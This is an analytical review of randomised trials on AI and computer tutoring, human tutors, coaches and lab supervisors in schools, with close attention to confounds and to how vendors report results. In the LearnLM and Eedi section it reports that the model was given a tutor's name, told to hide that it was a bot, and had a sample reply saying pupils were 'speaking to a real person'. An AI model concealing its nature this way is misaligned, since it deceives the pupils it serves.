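A fair comparison with human tutors also has to use the same kind of test. Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of "intelligent tutoring systems", programs that give hints while a pupil works through a problem. The software's average effect was 0.73 SD on tests written by researchers and 0.13 on standardised tests. The child tutors in the 1982 review did better on both, averaging 0.84 and 0.27. When the two kinds of test are not separated, the software has the higher median effect, at 0.66 SD compared with 0.40 across several reviews of human tutoring.

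Testing human and computer tutors in the same trial is safer still. Olney and colleagues tested Guru, a biology program modelled on expert tutors, against people who knew biology but were not expert tutors. Over nine weeks in 2011, 34 tenth-graders switched between the two in sessions of about 35 minutes. Compared with topics that the pupils had only studied in class, Guru raised scores on an immediate test by 0.71 SD and the human tutors by 0.66. One to two weeks later, the effects were 0.36 and 0.39. Bloom's figure came from a test taken straight after the course, so it does not show how much of the effect lasted.

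The sessions came on top of class lessons, so both sets of gains include the benefit of extra time. The comparison between Guru and the human tutors avoids this problem because both had the same time, topics and tests. But with so few pupils, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference between them.

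## What happens when the software stays the same and the human support changes?

Researchers can measure what people add to teaching software by giving every school the software and putting extra staff in only some of them. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports such an experiment in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Every school had Khan Academy, a free website of mathematics videos and exercises with instant feedback.

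In the school year before the experiment, Khan Academy trained teachers across 105 of the state's schools, ran a helpline and gave awards to the schools that did best, but only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils opened the site even once. The researchers then randomly chose 28 of the 83 schools in the experiment to receive a "lab-in-charge", a part-time worker whose only job was to make sure that pupils used the site properly. Over the next 31 weeks, pupils in these schools averaged 47.4 minutes of use a week, against 7.2 minutes in the other schools, and finished 0.44 standard deviations ahead in mathematics.

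The lab-in-charges scheduled two compulsory Khan Academy sessions a week for each class. They taught pupils to use a tablet, stopped them from switching to games and followed up on power cuts and internet failures. They also chose the exercises. At first these matched what the teacher had just covered, but for about six weeks the pupils worked on gaps from earlier years. Pupils who practised every week could win certificates, medals and earphones, and the lab-in-charges encouraged them to keep practising at home during the winter break. All this cost about $14 per pupil, most of it for the lab-in-charges' pay and training.

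The 0.44 figure comes from 74 of the schools. Three control schools had sent their pupils home before the final test, and the researchers left out six more because pupils seemed to have cheated on the first test. Four of those six had been given a lab-in-charge and later abandoned the programme for lack of devices, internet access or support. Including the six schools reduces average use to 39.6 minutes and the effect to 0.33 SD. The 0.33 figure is probably safer for a government considering hiring such staff, since some of its schools would abandon the programme too. In both analyses, more than four in ten registered pupils missed the final test, though the proportions were similar in schools with and without a lab-in-charge.

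### Who earned the 0.44?

The trial filled only half of the table that would separate the website's contribution from the lab-in-charge's:

| | No lab-in-charge | Lab-in-charge |
|---|---|---|
| No Khan Academy | not tested | not tested |
| Khan Academy | 0 | 0.44 |

The bottom row shows that the website was far more effective with a lab-in-charge than without one. But the lab-in-charges don't deserve all the credit, because their listed duties did not include explaining mathematics. Pupils got explanations and feedback from the website or from their class teachers, and both groups had class teachers.

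Pupils without a lab-in-charge used the site for only about seven minutes a week, almost as if they had no software. The 0.44 is therefore close to the effect of the whole package. That effect might have required both the software and the lab-in-charge, or a lab-in-charge with printed exercises, two fixed sessions a week and a supply of medals might have done nearly as well. Deciding between these explanations would require the data missing from the top row.

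The intervention also included extra study time. The school timetable was the same in both groups, so the sessions at school replaced other mathematics work. But 15 of the 37 extra minutes of mathematics practice a week came outside school hours. Over 31 weeks, that adds up to nearly eight more hours of mathematics, which might have helped with any decent set of exercises.

The lab-in-charges seem to have improved the quality of practice as well as the amount. J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, reports in its summary, *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, that pupils in the comparison schools mastered about two skills per hour on the site, while pupils with a lab-in-charge mastered almost one more. Measuring only minutes of use therefore understates the staff's contribution.

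Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to effective teaching software is organisation, and that technology and content matter less. Their results fit the claim about organisation well, but the trial can't show that technology and content matter less, because every school had the same website and nobody tested a better or worse one.

Another Indian programme, Mindspark, provides similar evidence about staffing. In its third year, the staff in charge of the labs were present less often, and use of the software fell by about half. Use recovered only after several months of intensive monitoring.

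### When helpers make little difference

Human support does not always raise use by much. In the two Stanford trials of an AI reading program, Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned children to use it alone or with a helper who did not teach. District A had 174 children at five after-school sites, and District B had 181 at two schools. Among children without a helper, only 61% in District A and 53% in District B ever opened the program. Having a helper did not clearly change those proportions.

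Children with helpers did read more stories, by 71% in District A and 80% in District B. These percentages sound impressive because the starting point was so low. In District A, the increase was from about 0.28 stories a week to 0.48. The contrast with Uttar Pradesh is clearer in minutes:

| Trial | Weekly minutes without helper | Weekly minutes with helper | Extra use over the whole trial | Effect on test scores |
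|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh, mathematics | 7.2 | 47.4 | about 21 hours | 0.44 SD |
| District A, reading | 2.2 | 3.2 | 22 minutes | −0.05 SD |
| District B, reading | 5.2 | 9.7 | 98 minutes | −0.13 SD |

Neither reading result differs clearly from zero, and trials this small could easily miss a modest gain. But it would be surprising if 22 minutes of reading practice, spread over several months, visibly affected reading test scores. The trials therefore provide very little evidence about whether the program teaches reading well, because the helpers in these schools did not get children to use it enough.

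The main problem seems to have been weeks with no use. In weeks when children without a helper did log in, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. But they logged in during only about four weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Either the children did something else during many of the sessions, or those sessions never took place, in which case a helper couldn't have done much.

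One school in District B was an exception. Its children averaged 18 minutes a week on the program without a helper and 27 with one. Even the unaided children there used it more than the helped children at any other site. With only 25 children at that school, the figures are rough, but they suggest that what the school did mattered more than whether a child had a helper.

That may also explain much of the difference from Uttar Pradesh, where the lab-in-charges had the authority to make sessions compulsory. The comparison is loose, though, because the Indian pupils were older, studied a different subject and lived at school, which made them much easier to find at practice time.

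### Coaching the teachers instead

A school could also try to change what its existing teachers do. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, tested this in Arlington, Texas, with 224 teachers and almost 11,000 pupils. Half the teachers got a coach, usually a university student, who met them online for about half an hour a week. The coaches helped the teachers plan Khan Academy practice, read the data on pupils' progress and spot pupils who were stuck. The target was an hour of practice per pupil per week.

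Across all grades, coaching had no clear effect on state mathematics test scores. In grades 3 to 6, where pupils of coached teachers practised for about 35 minutes a week, scores rose by 0.17 SD, or 0.12 SD after adjusting for differences between the pupils. In grades 7 and 8, where practice averaged about 8 minutes a week, the estimated effect was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero.

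The same coaching led to very different amounts of use between the two age groups. The younger pupils had 70 minutes of mathematics a day and usually stayed with one teacher, who could find time for practice elsewhere in the day. The older ones had 50 minutes and then moved on to another teacher. These schedules are a plausible explanation for the difference. However, the researchers split the results by age because they had seen how much use differed, so the gain in the lower grades is weaker evidence than a clear effect across the whole sample would have been.

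Pupils of uncoached teachers hardly used Khan Academy at all. As in Uttar Pradesh, the support and the software in effect arrived together.

The interviews show that teachers did much of the work. Those whose classes practised most had a fixed time for it each week, watched the results as they came in and followed up with pupils who fell behind. Many handed out sweets, stickers or small trophies, which at least one teacher bought with their own money. When asked why their class did so well, one teacher said, "Maybe I just have an expectation that it gets done." A teacher whose class practised little admitted that they didn't really want to do it either.

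### Adding human tutors to an AI tutor

In the trials above, pupils without extra support used the software so little that it is hard to tell what human support adds for pupils who do use it. Two studies led from Carnegie Mellon University come closer to showing this, because they took place in schools where pupils already used a mathematics program in class. The programs, i-Ready and IXL, choose exercises to suit each pupil, and the researchers call them AI tutors.

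*Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two successive years of seventh-graders at one American school. In the first year, pupils used the i-Ready software without human tutors. In the second, university students joined the Monday sessions by video call. Each tutor moved between about four pupils, so each pupil got five to eight minutes of personal attention per session. The researchers matched about 360 tutored pupils with about 320 from the year before by background and autumn test scores.

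The tutored pupils advanced through the program's lessons by 0.20 grade levels a month, compared with 0.16 for the other pupils, a difference of 0.36 grade levels over nine months. The study reports this difference in growth as the tutored group's lead. But by the study's own estimates, the tutored group started 0.12 grade levels lower, so its lead at the end would be about 0.24. The starting gap was small enough to be due to chance.

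On the state test, the tutored pupils did no better (−0.04 SD). Gurung and colleagues suggest that the test missed some of the pupils' progress, because most of them were working on sixth-grade material and the test covered seventh-grade mathematics. That may be right, or the tutors may have helped pupils pass the program's quizzes without teaching them much they could use elsewhere. Quiz results can't rule this out, since a pupil who gets help during a lesson may well do better on the quiz that follows.

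Comparing one year with the next has a more basic weakness, because matching similar pupils doesn't remove other differences between the years. The number of teachers went from three to four, and the school may have changed in ways nobody recorded. Schools were also still recovering from the pandemic, and a new year group might have improved faster anyway. These changes could have hidden a benefit on the state test just as easily as they could have created the appearance of one inside the program.

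A second study, *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), compared the same 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 across one school year. They used IXL without tutors in the autumn and with remote tutors twice a week in the spring. Tutors approached pupils whose earlier scores were below the median for their grade, while pupils at or above the median had to ask for help.

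The researchers focused on the 287 pupils closest to the median. In the spring these pupils spent 25% more time on IXL and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their growth on a standardised test also rose by 61 percentage points, measured against the growth expected from national averages. Among all pupils with earlier scores, the rise was 26 points, which could be due to chance.

The 61 points depend heavily on those national averages. In grades 5 and 6, the expected gain is 6 test points between autumn and winter but only 4 between winter and spring, partly because the second interval is shorter. A pupil who gained the same 7 points in each period would go from 117% to 175% of expected growth. Expecting less growth in a shorter period is reasonable, but the result depends on the assumption that this school would otherwise have followed the national pattern.

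Spring also differs from autumn in other ways, because by then pupils know the software, teachers know their pupils, and state examinations may be getting close. The study had no group that went through the spring without tutors, so it can't separate the effect of tutoring from these changes. Gurung and colleagues attribute the gains to a combination of factors, including the teachers, the tutors' behaviour and the use of the AI tutor.

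One comparison in the study avoids the problem of the seasons because the pupils used the same software in the same months. Those just below the median got about seven and a half minutes of a tutor's time per session, while those just above it got one to three minutes. The two groups showed no clear difference in growth. This might mean that a little help on request is enough for average pupils, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two kinds of support work equally well.

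### Replacing half of the tutoring with software

Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?*, started with a tutoring programme that already worked. Saga Education, which ran the programme, assigned two pupils to each tutor and wanted to serve more pupils without hiring more tutors. In the new version, four ninth-graders shared one tutor. Two worked with the tutor while the other two used ALEKS, a program that selects problems and gives hints, and they swapped the next day.

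In the 2018–19 school year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,005 pupils in Chicago and New York to be offered this class or to receive ordinary schooling. The offer raised mathematics scores by 0.19 SD on average. About a fifth of the pupils offered the class never attended, and the estimated effect on those who did was 0.23 SD. For an earlier trial of Saga's full tutoring, Gurung and colleagues give a comparable figure of 0.26 SD, while Bhatt and colleagues give 0.28 SD. The new version needed half as many tutors and cost about 30% less per pupil.

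ALEKS may have done almost as much for pupils as a human tutor, or a tutor on two or three days a week may be nearly as good as a tutor on five, whatever pupils do on the other days. In the second case, pupils could have spent the alternate days on worksheets and lost very little. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group with a tutor every other day and no software.

Both versions also gave pupils an extra mathematics class of about 50 minutes a day, usually in place of an elective such as a foreign language, so some of the 0.23 SD may come from the extra time. Nobody randomly assigned pupils between full tutoring and the mixed version. The two figures come from separate trials with different pupils, so their closeness is encouraging but doesn't prove that the versions work equally well.

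The trial supports copying the mixed version, but not dropping the remaining tutors to save more money, because no group used ALEKS every day without a tutor at the table.

### A better second year

Human support can also change without anyone planning it, as teachers get used to a program. This may have happened in a large trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines a textbook with software. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran the trial in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven American states. It matched similar schools and randomly chose which would use the course and which would keep their usual one. Each school took part for two years, with mostly new pupils in the second.

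The course had no clear effect in the first year, and evaluators who stopped there would have dismissed the product. In the second year, it raised high school algebra scores by about 0.2 SD.

The software is meant to keep pupils on each section until they master it, so one might guess that the second year went better because schools followed this rule more closely. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, checked the software's logs for 4,460 pupils in 18 of the high schools and found the reverse:

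| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on algebra scores in high schools | none clear | about 0.2 SD |
| Median hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Median problems attempted | 309 | 228 |
| Sections that ended in mastery | 85% | 81% |
| Sections that ended with a teacher moving the pupil on | 1% | 2% |

Schools also departed more often from the standard order of topics. In the second year, many asked Carnegie Learning, the publisher, for customised versions to fit their state's standards or test dates. Texas schools switched almost entirely to these. Their teachers moved pupils on early in about 14% of sections, up from 3%.

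In the year when the course worked better, pupils spent less time on the software and schools followed its designers' intentions less closely. One explanation is that teachers had learned how to fit the software into their lessons. They may have skipped topics their pupils didn't need and spent that time on more effective teaching. Israni and colleagues raise the related possibility that use fell among pupils who gained little from the software and rose among those who gained more.

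Moving pupils on early was probably not what helped. Pupils whom teachers had moved on scored about 0.15 SD lower than similar classmates. Teachers may have chosen pupils who were already struggling in ways the earlier test did not pick up, but the result gives no reason to think that skipping ahead raised scores. The customised order of topics is more likely to have helped, since it may have brought forward material that was on the test.

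The improvement may also have had little to do with how schools used the software. The course included a textbook and a different style of classroom teaching, and teachers may have become better at those. In the first year, the disruption of a new course could have cancelled out its benefit. The second group of pupils may have suited the course better. Carnegie Learning also released new versions of the software during the trial, so the software did not stay exactly the same.

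The logs aren't enough to settle which explanation is right, because they cover only schools that had the course, and nobody randomly assigned teachers to follow or ignore the mastery rule. Teachers' growing experience seems the most natural explanation, and it would mean that the software's benefit depended on staff spending a year learning to use it. A stronger test would introduce the same version of the software in two groups of schools a year apart, then compare teachers experienced with it to beginners in the same year.

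## What happens when the staff stay and the AI is added or removed?

If every pupil has a human tutor and a random half of the tutors also get an AI, the difference between the two halves shows what the AI adds to human tutoring. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in nine schools in the southern United States, run with FEV Tutor, a company that tutors by online chat. The roughly 1,800 pupils, in grades 3 to 8, had all scored below grade level on the previous spring's state test.

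The researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors, of whom 782 were still taking part when the trial began in March 2024. For two months, about half of them had an on-screen button that suggested a reply to the pupil, based on the lesson topic and the last ten messages. Pupils never dealt with the AI directly; their tutor could send the suggestion, edit it, or ask for one that used another strategy, such as a simpler question or a similar problem.

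Each session ended with a short test, called an exit ticket, which pupils took without the tutor's help. They passed it in 66% of sessions if their tutor had the AI and in 62% if not. The gain was largest for the tutors whom the company had rated lowest before the trial, whose pupils passed in 56% of sessions without the AI and 65% with it, and it shrank as the ratings rose. Good tutors probably already knew much of what the AI suggested, so a company with excellent staff should expect a gain of less than four points.

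Both groups of pupils had a tutor, the same chat platform and the same kind of lessons, so any benefit from extra time, encouragement or supervision cancels out. In the invented example of the education authority, this is the comparison between 60 and 70, which shows what software adds to existing staff. It can't show how pupils would do with the AI and no tutor.

The two groups of tutors had different training. Those with the AI studied examples of pupils' mistakes paired with expert-style replies, then practised on each other. The rest took the company's standard training module. Some of the four points may come from this difference in training, and a company could provide the same preparation without buying any AI.

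The training matters because tutors used the AI in only 29% of the sessions in which they had it. If the AI helped only when they used it, the gain in those sessions must have been about 4 ÷ 0.29, or 14 points, which is the figure Wang and colleagues report for actual use. But tutors may have carried good habits from the training, or from earlier suggestions, into sessions where they didn't use the AI. In that case 14 points is too high. A third group of tutors with the training but not the AI would have shown how much the training helped on its own.

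The AI had no clear effect on end-of-year standardised tests in mathematics or reading. This is weak evidence against it, because the researchers assigned the AI to tutors rather than to pupils. Pupils met various tutors over the two months, and most had few or no sessions with one who had the AI. The exit ticket tested one topic minutes after the lesson, when tutoring usually looks best. It is not known whether the extra four points lasted.

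### When the AI writes and the tutor checks

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), the AI had a much larger role. LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching, drafted every message to the pupil in a tutoring chat. An expert tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it, which makes the tutor a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

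The trial took place in 2025 on Eedi, a British mathematics platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get pre-written hints when they made a mistake and 74 to get live tutoring. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a tutor working alone or a tutor checking LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

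A session began when a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong. These are the success rates afterwards:

| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the best test of learning, because pupils answered that question on a new topic without help. LearnLM's lead over tutors working alone was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the LearnLM sessions were better. Eedi announced that the combination "outperforms human only support", but that claim is too firm because the range includes zero.

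The true difference may also be larger than 5.5 points. Tutors said in interviews that they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts, and they could have used these when working alone. That would have improved the results that LearnLM's were compared with.

Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered, often to delete an emoji. About 44% of their edits adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 20% or so changed the tone. One tutor said some pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest, so she overrode the model.

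Even with 76.4% of messages approved, tutors would still intervene in many conversations. If their larger changes were spread randomly across messages, a conversation with five drafts would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one. The changes probably clustered in difficult conversations, so the true share of such conversations would be lower. But pupils would also be most likely to give up on an unsupervised AI in those difficult conversations.

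The researchers report only five factual errors, 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. However, they describe looking for errors among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. This count would miss any mistake that a tutor approved without noticing, so five is a minimum. LearnLM's instructions also gave it a lot of help with the mathematics, including the pupil's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer, all from Eedi's library of questions.

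Before the trial, pupils learned that their tutors might use AI support. During a session, they could not tell from the screen whether they had a tutor alone or a tutor checking LearnLM's messages. The model's instructions gave it a tutor's name and told it not to let pupils know it was a bot. One sample reply for rude pupils reminded them that they were "speaking to a real person". A real person was approving the messages, but pupils might put less effort into a chat they know is with a machine, so the results may not carry over to an openly automated service.

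The trial provides decent evidence that AI with an expert checker can do at least as well as the expert alone. Like any trial in which a person checks every output, it can't show how the AI would do by itself, and neither can the approval rate. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) takes the edits as a sign that even a model tuned for teaching may need human oversight, while a vendor could take the same approval rate as proof that the model is nearly ready to work alone. Some of the messages that tutors rewrote might have worked just as well unedited, and some that they approved might not have been their first choice. To learn how the AI does alone, researchers would have to let some drafts through unchecked.

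Eedi's next trial doesn't do this either. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study of 1,525 pupils in ten schools, with two AI groups that differ in how much information the model has about each pupil. A tutor reviews every message in both groups. According to the trial's registration, Brazão (2026), *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, each pupil stays in one group throughout and takes an independent standardised test. The study can therefore measure lasting gains better than the first one could. Eedi planned to publish results in summer 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

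### Removing the checker

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), adults preparing for an exam used AI tutors that nobody checked. The study randomly assigned students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. Before and after that hour, the students answered questions without help in the style of the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate courses. The analysis covers 2,383 people.

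Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Their average gain was 0.6 points below that of students with human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above. Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutor equivalent because they had decided in advance to ignore differences of up to about 4 points. That margin is generous when the benefit is only about 6 points, but a 4-point gap falls outside the plausible range. They established equivalence for the mathematical questions but not for the verbal ones.

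This is much closer to an AI-only condition than the Eedi trial was. People still wrote the instructions for the AI tutors, but these were deliberately brief, and the models planned the lessons and made up the practice problems themselves. With no checker, students had to notice mistakes themselves. They disputed about 11% of the mathematics practice answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the model with the most complaints, although some of those students were doubtless wrong.

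The comparison with the videos also includes the benefit of spending an hour on GRE questions, so a practice book might have produced part of the 6 points. The researchers left out sessions with unfinished tests, low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs, so the result describes students who worked properly for an hour, which many pupils in an ordinary school would not do.

Evidence on school mathematics is less favourable to AI. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one tuition from a person.

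### An AI tutor that pupils seldom consulted

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied what happens when pupils can choose whether to talk to an AI tutor. The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set up to give hints and ask questions without supplying answers.

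The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which used no software in four schools, only software in four, and a mixture in ten. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so the trial changed what pupils did in the sessions without giving them more time or more staff.

Assignment to the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. The effect was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. The two-year average falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second-year effect just meets it.

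These are intention-to-treat effects. Oreopoulos and Low kept pupils in the analysis after they left the remedial sessions, as many did once their scores had improved. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades spent on average about 61% of their terms in the sessions. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. This assumes that pupils stopped benefiting when they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

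Khanmigo's share of this gain was probably small, because pupils rarely used it. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent it at least one message. But the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages contained little mathematics:

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
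| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Khanmigo's questions invited short replies, so a bare answer doesn't necessarily show laziness. Still, pupils mostly worked without the tutor, even though it was a click away and the room was supervised. Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, and the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote.

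Oreopoulos and Low therefore attribute the gain mainly to structured practice. Khan Academy used each pupil's test results to choose exercises at the right level, and pupils spent about 30 minutes a week on them. The gain per hour was also similar to estimates for Khan Academy without AI.

They also offer a less convincing argument. Among pupils in the programme, those who mastered more skills improved more, while those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better than others who had mastered the same number of skills. But if Khanmigo helped pupils master skills, this comparison would hide that benefit. Oreopoulos and Low treat the analysis as descriptive, and the low use of Khanmigo is much stronger evidence.

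The trial can't measure Khanmigo's contribution directly, because the chosen grades got the exercises and the AI tutor together. To separate the two, some classes would have had to use Khan Academy with the chat switched off. In a small companion experiment in one class, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomised both access to an AI tutor and whether pupils had to use it after a mistake. The AI helped pupils get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

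In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder draws a more favourable conclusion. Khan treats 0.14 as the most important number and thinks 0.06 and 0.08 understate the result. He points out that 14 of the 18 schools used other software in their control groups, so the trial compared Khan Academy with competing products rather than with no software. This is a fair point, and useful to a district that already pays for such products.

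The 0.14 is the effect on all the pupils, scaled up. Khan says the researchers got it by isolating pupils who stayed in the sessions all year, but they deliberately avoided this. Pupils left when they improved, so comparing only those who stayed would have excluded the programme's successes. The figure also covers Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, as Khan acknowledges, so it doesn't show how much the AI added.

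Khan and the researchers agree that pupils hardly used Khanmigo. Khan blames pupils' reluctance to ask for help and a design that offered it only when they asked. He says Khan Academy has rebuilt the product to make the tutor part of practice. That may work better, but the Tennessee results come from the older version and can't be evidence for the new one.

### Taking the AI away before the test

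Pupils may also use an AI heavily and learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. All had the same mathematics lessons and practice problems. During practice, some could use an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, some had a version designed for tutoring, and some had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

Pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on the examination, which they took without it. The practice scores were a joint product of the pupil and the AI, and a school that looked only at them would have concluded that GPT-4 was a great success. The most likely explanation is that pupils asked for answers and copied them. A more accurate model wouldn't make copying less tempting, and might make it more so.

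The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, and pupils who used it scored about the same on the examination as pupils without AI. Its prompts told it to give hints and withhold answers, but they also contained correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. People often credit the results to the instruction, but the experiment didn't test it separately from the teachers' material, so it can't show which of them prevented the harm.

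Other studies fit this pattern only partly. The SCALE Initiative finds that pupils usually do better while they have AI, but that results are mixed once they work without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), neither unrestricted AI (0.04 SD) nor guided AI (−0.12 SD) clearly changed scores on an exam taken without AI, although students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

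Adding AI to a university course has also backfired. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their classes in autumn 2025, while the others taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The design tests the AI's effect about as directly as Tutor CoPilot's, but with 15 professors in each group, a few unusually good or bad teachers could affect the result.

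Larger tests of newer models are planned. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how…* announces trials in English schools for 2027. In one, pupils will revise science with a guided AI, a standard AI or no AI, then take an unaided test one to two weeks later.

### How much of the lesson did the instructors write?

One of the most favourable results for AI tutoring comes from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught students one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, and randomised which lesson each student took with the tutor. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work through problems with instructors on hand instead of listening to a lecture. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students gained roughly twice as much with the AI tutor on a test taken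 immediately afterwards.

The instructors had done much of the AI's work beforehand. They wrote the questions, decided their order and put a step-by-step solution to each one in the tutor's instructions, so GPT-4 only had to explain solutions that physicists had already worked out. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* calls the tutor "content-rich prompt engineered".

Another university could copy this material for the same two lessons, but a lecturer in a different subject would have to write new questions and solutions. The Harvard trial gives no estimate of what the AI would achieve without such material.

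Students in the AI lesson could also set their own pace and get immediate feedback, whereas a class has to move on together. A web page with the same questions and solutions but no chat would also let students work at their own pace, so comparing the AI tutor with such a page would show how much the conversation added.

### Which trials isolate the AI best?

Judged by how little besides the AI differed between their groups, the main trials rank roughly as follows, from most to least direct:

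| | Trial | Compared with | What differed besides the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 | Same lessons and problems, no AI | Very little |
| 2 | Tutor CoPilot | Tutors without AI | Tutors' training |
| 3 | LearnLM and Eedi | The same tutors without AI | Tutors checked messages instead of writing them |
| 4 | StudentBench | Unrelated videos | An hour spent on GRE questions |
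| 5 | Khanmigo | Usual remedial sessions | The exercises and how the software chose them |
| 6 | Harvard physics | Active-learning class | The instructor's presence, the pace and the format |

The order of the last two trials is debatable. Unlike the Harvard trial, the Tennessee trial kept the staff and timetable the same, but the Harvard students used the AI throughout the lesson.

A highly ranked trial isn't the best guide to every decision. Bastani and colleagues isolate the effect of an open chat window very well, but few schools would now give pupils one during practice. A district deciding whether to buy Khan Academy for its remedial classes will learn more from the Tennessee trial, which tested the whole package under ordinary conditions for two years.

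## Do the heaviest users show what the software can do?

When many pupils barely open a program, an average result can hide what it does for the pupils who use it properly. Vendors therefore often recommend a number of minutes a week and report results for the pupils who reach it. Khan Academy reports that in one Pennsylvania school district, middle-school pupils who practised for at least 30 minutes a week had 33% higher growth on a standard mathematics test than those who practised for less than 15.

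A selection effect can produce a gap like this even if the software teaches nothing. Suppose that 100 pupils get a program that has no effect on their learning. Twenty of them are keen on mathematics and will gain 10 points over the year, while the other 80 will gain 6. Most of the keen pupils reach the target, but few of the others do:

| | Keen pupils (each gains 10) | Other pupils (each gains 6) | Average gain |
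|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 30 minutes a week | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Did not reach it | 5 | 75 | 6.25 |

Pupils who reached the target gained 44% more than the rest, and the vendor could truthfully publish that figure. Adjusting for test scores at the start of the year might not remove the gap, because keen pupils can start with the same scores as their classmates and then learn faster.

Good teachers can produce the same pattern. If a teacher explains mathematics well and also keeps a fixed time for the program, her class will have more minutes of use and higher scores than the class next door. Attendance matters too, since a child who is often ill misses other lessons as well as the software sessions. The bias can also run the other way. If a school gives extra practice to pupils who are falling behind, heavy users may do worse than their classmates even though the software helps them.

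### The 5 percent problem

In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt collected published results for four mathematics programs. Each covers only pupils who used the program as recommended:

| Program | Year of study | Effect among pupils who used it as recommended |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBox | 2016 | 0.20 SD |
| i-Ready | 2019 | 0.22 SD |
| Khan Academy | 2022 | 0.26 SD |
| IXL | 2023 | 0.14 SD |

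In the Khan Academy study, 4.7% of pupils met the recommendation of at least 30 minutes a week. Holt says the proportions for the other programs were similarly low. Even if the software caused the whole 0.26 SD, the average effect across all pupils would be only about 0.01 SD (0.047 × 0.26), assuming pupils who didn't meet the recommendation gained nothing.

A small percentage can still be a large sample. Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill analysed 181,000 pupils in 99 districts who used the same product (*Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*), and 4.7% of that number is about 8,500. According to Holt, federal rules on buying programs for low-performing schools require evidence from a few hundred pupils, but not from any minimum share of users.

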